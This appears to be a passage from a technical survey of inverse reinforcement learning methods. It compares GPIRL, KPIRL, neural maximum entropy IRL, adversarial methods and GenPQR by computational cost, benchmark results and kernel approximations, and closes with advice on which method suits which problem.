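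Likelihood-based methods such as GPIRL have no equally simple limit, so the evidence comes from experiments. In Levine and colleagues' object worlds, GPIRL needed only 16 short demonstrations. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares GPIRL and linear maximum entropy IRL with weighted versions of both in the 32 by 32 object world. With eight or fewer demonstrations, the two original methods performed about equally well, and weighted GPIRL clearly beat both. With discrete features and fewer than 32 demonstrations, however, the weighted linear method beat both GP methods, so a flexible reward is not always an advantage when data are scarce.

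The table shows how the other two costs grow. S is the number of states, n the number of state-action pairs in the demonstrations, d the number of features, N the number of distinct feature vectors, m the number of inducing points and w the number of weights in a neural network.

| Method | Forward problems | Arithmetic for the reward | Effect of more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear projection | One per iteration | Sd per iteration | One pass to average the features |
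| Linear maximum entropy | One per gradient step | Sd per step | One pass to average the features |
| KPIRL | One per iteration | N² per iteration | One pass to count visits |
| GPIRL | One per gradient step | dm² + m³ + Smd per step | More inducing points, unless capped |
| KDMRL | None during learning | nm + m³, once | Linear in n if m is fixed |
| Neural maximum entropy | One per gradient step | Sw per step | One pass to count visits |
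| Adversarial neural methods | None in full, but many small policy updates | w per simulated or recorded step | More examples for the network to classify |

Choi and colleagues report that KDMRL's running time grows linearly with the number of demonstrations, but in their driving experiment they used every training input as an inducing point. Solving for the weights then takes time proportional to (n + 1,000)³, which grows much faster than linearly when n is large.

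The computation needed to solve a forward problem depends mostly on the dynamics. On a grid of 10,000 cells with five actions that always succeed, one sweep of the Bellman equations takes about 50,000 operations. With γ = 0.9, 88 sweeps reduce the error by a factor of 10,000, so the whole forward problem takes about 4.4 million operations. If every action could lead to any cell, it would take 44 billion. A robot with continuous joint angles has no list of states to sweep through, and its learner may need thousands of simulated runs to solve a single forward problem.

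### KPIRL, GPIRL and linear projection on grid worlds

Rucker and colleagues compared KPIRL with GPIRL and with Abbeel and Ng's linear projection on random grid worlds, using an open-source toolkit for IRL research. The agent could move in four directions or stay, and every move succeeded. The researchers set each cell's reward by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and raising it to the eighth power. Half of the rewards are therefore below 0.004, and only about 8% are above 0.5. In a world of 15 by 15 cells, that 8% is about 19 cells, scattered at random.

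The learner received one yes-or-no feature for each row and each column, showing whether that row or column was at or beyond the agent's own. A linear reward in these features can be any function of the row plus any function of the column, so it can have one peak anywhere on the grid. But if two good cells lie at opposite corners of a rectangle, the other two corners must have the same total reward as the good cells, even if the other two are actually worthless.

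The features also affect the kernel. The feature vectors of two cells differ in one place for each step between the cells, so the squared distance between the vectors is the number of steps. A Gaussian kernel on these features is then exp(−steps/(2ℓ²)), which has the sharp peak of a Laplace kernel on the grid. This shape suits rewards that change abruptly from cell to cell.

Rucker and colleagues measured the percentage of the optimal value lost by following the best policy for the learned reward. They first varied the number of expert trajectories in worlds of 225 states, then kept the number of trajectories at 100 and varied the number of states. GPIRL lost the least value in every setting. KPIRL was typically about 5% behind, and linear projection was worst. The running times of KPIRL and linear projection stayed near zero, while GPIRL's grew quickly with the number of states.

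They recommend KPIRL for large datasets and large state spaces, and GPIRL when accuracy matters most, the state space is fairly small and there are few demonstrations. Their own web game had a large dataset and a large state space, and they could not get GPIRL to finish on it in an acceptable time.

The benchmark supports this advice only for small worlds. In these worlds, N equals the number of states, so at 225 states KPIRL's kernel matrix has about 50,000 entries. At 10,000 distinct feature vectors it would have 100 million, and each iteration would also require solving a larger forward problem. Rucker and colleagues deliberately made the rewards nonlinear, so linear projection's last place was expected. They were also testing their own method, and they report averages over "many" worlds without giving the number.

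Each cell's reward was independent of its neighbours' rewards, so a kernel could not help by sharing evidence between cells. The benchmark did not test transfer either.

The comparison also doesn't show why GPIRL was more accurate. GPIRL learns its kernel while KPIRL uses a fixed one, and the two methods also choose rewards differently. Either difference could account for the 5% gap in accuracy. Running KPIRL with the kernel GPIRL learned would help separate the two effects.

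### Neural networks as reward functions

Rucker and colleagues did not test a neural method, because the one they considered, generative adversarial imitation learning, does not produce a complete reward that they could show to players. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner's *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a neural method that does produce a complete reward. It keeps the maximum entropy model but replaces the linear reward with a network that computes a state's reward from its features.

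At each step, the learner computes the reward of every state, solves the soft Bellman equations, computes the expected visits d(s), and changes the network's weights θ in the direction

Σ (dₑ(s) − d(s)) × ∂R(s)/∂θ,

where dₑ(s) is the expert's visits. The first factor raises the reward of states that the expert visits more often than the model predicts. The second is the effect of each weight on the reward, which backpropagation computes. For a linear reward, the second factor is the feature vector, and the formula is Ziebart and colleagues' gradient. For a kernel reward it is k(sᵢ, s), which gives the same type of gradient as Anahtarci and colleagues' method.

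The three versions therefore solve the same number of forward problems per step. They differ in how they connect the rewards of different states and in whether the learner can get stuck at a local optimum. The objective is concave in the weights of a linear or kernel reward but not in a network's weights, so a network's result can depend on its starting weights.

Wulfmeier and colleagues give two reasons for preferring a neural network to GPIRL. To compute the reward for one state, GPIRL must compare that state with every inducing point, whereas the computation a network needs per state doesn't grow with the amount of data. A reward that varies rapidly may also need so many inducing points that GPIRL becomes impractical.

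The first reason is weak at moderate sizes. With nine features and 100 inducing points, a kernel reward takes roughly 1,000 multiplications and 100 exponentials per state, while a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each takes about 11,000 multiplications. The second reason is stronger, as the binary world shows. Its nine colours can form 512 blocks, of which 126 have a reward of 1 and another 126 a reward of −1. Neighbouring blocks often have opposite rewards, so a Gaussian kernel on the colours needs close to one centre per block. A network can add up the colours in its first layer, so it only has to learn how the reward depends on the total.

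Wulfmeier and colleagues compared a network with two hidden layers against GPIRL, linear maximum entropy IRL and a method that forms logical combinations of discrete features. The simulated expert took random actions 30% of the time. They report that the network performed about as well as the best earlier methods on an existing benchmark and better than them on the binary world, a new benchmark with rapidly varying rewards. This result does not rule out kernels for such rewards, since Jin and colleagues' stacked Gaussian processes later did well on the binary world too. The task would also be easy for GPIRL if a designer supplied the number of blue cells as a feature.

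A network can also learn its own spatial features. Wulfmeier and colleagues added convolutions to theirs so that it could work from raw maps. The convolutions process a patch of the map around each state, so the states must form a regular grid.

Neural networks have a disadvantage where data are scarce because, unlike a Gaussian process, they don't return to a prior mean far from the data. *CWAE-IRL* (2019) compares several methods on an object world of size 10. The deep maximum entropy reward was too high in places and tended to be negative in states that the demonstrations rarely visited. The linear maximum entropy method and Ramachandran and Amir's method failed completely. The comparison is a set of reward maps for one world and doesn't include a Gaussian process.

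### Sampling instead of planning

A network makes a reward more flexible, but learning it still requires solving a forward problem at every gradient step. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, avoids this by estimating the maximum entropy model's constant Z from sampled paths. If the current policy produces path ζ with probability q(ζ), the average of exp(R(ζ))/q(ζ) over many samples estimates Z, a method called importance sampling. The estimate is poor if the policy rarely produces high-reward paths, so the learner improves the policy as it learns the reward.

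Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from the same year, uses a classifier, which Kim and Park replaced with a kernel distance. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), from 2018, splits that classifier into a reward and a shaping potential so the reward can be used on its own. These methods made IRL possible in environments whose states cannot all be listed. Osa and colleagues name learned robot motion planning as one application of guided cost learning.

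A kernel applied directly to high-dimensional inputs can measure similarity poorly. In an image, a ball that moves by its own width changes as many pixels as one that crosses the screen, so a Gaussian kernel on the pixels gives both moves the same similarity value. A learner with such a kernel would need demonstrations for nearly every position of the ball.

Kernels can still be useful if a network supplies the features, as in Bajgar and colleagues' QVIRL, which learned two Atari games from pixels. That result doesn't show how well GPIRL or KPIRL would perform on the same games, because their kernels use features the designer chose.

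### IRL as classification and regression

Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, avoid both planning and adversarial training. They assume that the expert follows the soft Bellman model, so the rewards that explain its policy π are log π(a | s) and all shaped versions of it. The researcher chooses among these by fixing an average of the rewards in each state:

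Σ μ(a | s) R(s, a) = g(s).

Here μ is a reference policy and g is a known function. For example, if μ always does nothing and g is zero, the condition is that doing nothing is worth zero. Economists have long used conditions like this to model choices such as when to replace a bus engine. The method, GenPQR, has four steps.

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and take the logs of its probabilities, û(s, a).
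2. Set Q to zero. For each recorded move from s to s′, compute y = û(s, a) − g(s) + γ Σ μ(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′).
3. Fit a new Q by regressing y on (s, a), then recompute y. Repeat until Q settles.
4. Return R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′ | s) Q(s, a′) + g(s).

Steps 2 and 3 only evaluate the fixed policy μ, so the method doesn't have to solve the forward problem of finding the best policy. It uses the recorded moves in place of a transition model.

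The answer depends on the condition being true. Suppose the learner in the corridor assumes that staying is worth zero in every cell, although it is worth 1 in cell 3. With unlimited data, GenPQR returns 9 for each step into cell 3, −9 for each step out of it, and 0 for everything else. This reward fits the expert's behavior perfectly. But if someone builds a wall between cells 2 and 3, an agent in cell 2 that maximizes this reward will push against the wall forever, because it collects 9 for each attempt.

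Van der Laan and colleagues prove that log π(a | s) gives the correct difference in value between any two policies if the dynamics and the discount factor don't change. In that case, the learner can skip every step except the first.

GenPQR was tested on simulated data with five-dimensional states and five actions, using 1,000 trajectories of ten steps. The results are averaged over 100 runs. The table shows how closely each learned reward matched the true one.

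| Method | Mean squared error | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| GenPQR, neural regression | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| GenPQR, boosted trees | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| DeepPQR | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Neural maximum entropy | 1.17 | 0.35 |
| AIRL | 2.17 | −0.01 |

DeepPQR is an earlier neural method that also assumes one action has a known reward. It learns only from occasions when the expert took that action, while GenPQR uses all the data. The gap between their errors widens as that action becomes rarer. When the researchers increased the number of actions from 5 to 40, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, but GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

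The other comparisons mainly show the value of the extra condition, which held in these simulations. AIRL's reward depended only on the state, so it could not represent the true reward, which also depended on the action. AIRL's policy was much more useful than its reward. When GenPQR used that policy in place of the classifier, GenPQR's reward had a correlation of 0.72 with the true one. An adversarial method can therefore imitate an expert well without recovering the expert's reward.

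### Kernel regression in GenPQR

None of the methods in these experiments used a kernel, but the theory covers any suitable form of regression. Kernel ridge regression fits the description. With a kernel on state-action pairs, the fitted function in step 3 is

Q(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), where α = (K + λI)⁻¹y.

Unlike GPIRL's likelihood, each regression has one measured target per recorded move, so the representer theorem gives the solution a finite form even in continuous environments. Only the targets y change between rounds, so the learner can factorise K + λI once and reuse the result.

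Van der Laan and colleagues' error bound requires a set of functions that includes zero and has bounded values. With a Gaussian kernel, the RKHS functions with norm at most B meet both requirements, because |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ ≤ B. The set must also contain a close approximation to the target of each new regression. With a smooth kernel, it may not do so if the dynamics change abruptly, for example at a wall.

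The bound has three main parts. The first comes from stopping after a finite number of rounds. It is multiplied by γ each round, so with γ = 0.9 it takes 44 rounds to fall to 1% of its starting value. In the experiments, the neural version ran for eight rounds and the boosted trees for four, which may explain part of the difference in their results. The second part is the regression error. The third comes from the classifier's error and grows as the expert becomes more predictable. If the rarest action has a probability of 0.01, the bound multiplies the classifier's error by at least 14, because the logs of small probabilities are hard to estimate. GenPQR is therefore a poor choice for an expert who almost always takes the best action.

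The bound also depends on the reference policy μ. If μ always picks an action that the expert chooses 16% of the time, the entire bound increases by a factor of at least 2.5. Other data can sometimes provide a better condition. In a test with 20 actions, van der Laan and colleagues added a second dataset that recorded states and noisy rewards but not actions. They used it to estimate the expert's average reward in each state, and took that estimate as g. With 5,000 extra trajectories, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.21.

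### Approximating a large kernel matrix

With 10,000 recorded moves, the kernel matrix has 100 million entries and occupies 800 megabytes at standard precision. Inverting it takes on the order of a trillion (10,000³) operations, or about ten seconds on a computer that performs 100 billion operations per second. That time is acceptable for GenPQR, which inverts the matrix only once. GPIRL changes its kernel at every step, so 1,000 steps with 10,000 inducing points would take nearly three hours, not counting the time spent solving the forward problems.

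The Nyström approximation selects m of the points as landmarks. If C holds the kernel values between all the points and the landmarks, and W holds those among the landmarks themselves, then

K ≈ C W⁻¹ Cᵀ.

The approximation is exact for any pair of points that includes a landmark. GPIRL already uses it, because its inducing points are landmarks and its reward formula gives the rewards exactly this covariance. Computing time scales with nm² instead of n³, and Jin and colleagues report the same reduction for their stacked Gaussian processes.

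Suppose the landmarks in the corridor are cells 1, 3 and 5. With a length scale of 1, the approximate similarity of cell 2 to itself is 0.65 instead of its exact value of 1, because the three landmarks can't represent a reward that is high in cell 2 alone. With a length scale of 3, it is 0.998. Landmarks therefore work well for smooth rewards and poorly for isolated spikes, unless there is a landmark at each spike.

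Random features take a different approach. For a Gaussian kernel, the learner draws D random frequencies ωⱼ from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/ℓ, and D random phases bⱼ between 0 and 2π. It then gives each state the features

zⱼ(x) = √(2/D) cos(ωⱼ·x + bⱼ).

The inner product of two states' features equals their kernel value on average, with a standard deviation of at most 1/√D, where D is the number of features. With 1,000 features, the error is typically 0.03 or less.

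The reward is now linear in ordinary features, so any linear IRL program can learn it. Linear projection with 1,000 random features approximates KPIRL without storing its N by N matrix. The disadvantage is that random features add noise to the similarity between distant states, which should be zero. If a policy's discounted visits total 10 and are concentrated in one place, a similarity error of 0.03 can produce a false reward of 0.3 far away.

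| For 10,000 points | Numbers to store | Operations to solve for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full kernel matrix | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Nyström, 500 landmarks | 5 million | 2.5 billion |
| 1,000 random features | 10 million | 10 billion |

Both approximations reduce the kernel arithmetic but leave the number of forward problems unchanged. The gain is smaller for KPIRL, which multiplies by the kernel matrix but never inverts it. One multiplication takes 100 million operations with the full matrix and about 10 million with 500 landmarks. This saving is hardly noticeable if each iteration also requires training a policy in a simulator, as in the web game.

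### Which method suits which problem

A linear reward is the best starting point when the designer can name the features that matter and has no reason to think they interact. It takes little computation, its weights are easy to read, and Levine and colleagues expected a Gaussian process to improve little on it in this case. Poor performance in new environments suggests that the features need a kernel or a network.

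GPIRL is the best-supported choice for a small problem with known dynamics, few demonstrations and a nonlinear reward, especially if the reward has to transfer. The designer must still supply informative features. With a few hundred inducing points, the number of states affects the amount of computation mainly through the forward problem, so GPIRL can handle much larger grids with a fast planner than with a slow one.

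KPIRL makes more sense when the main aim is to match the expert's performance and a mixture of policies is acceptable. It can handle a huge state space if there are only a few thousand distinct feature vectors and a simulator is available. It loses this advantage if training a policy for each reward is too slow.

When planning during learning is impossible, the choice between KDMRL and GenPQR depends on how the expert behaves. KDMRL suits an expert who spends most of the time in good situations, such as a careful driver. GenPQR suits an expert who tries every action reasonably often, provided the researcher knows something definite about the reward in each state. Kernel regression is a reasonable option for GenPQR when there are up to about 10,000 recorded moves and a handful of meaningful inputs.

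Neural rewards are the natural choice for images and other raw inputs, or when the reward depends on combinations of features that the designer can't anticipate. They require enough data to learn those features, and a simulator or a fast planner. A kernel on the network's features can also estimate where the learned values are uncertain, as in QVIRL.
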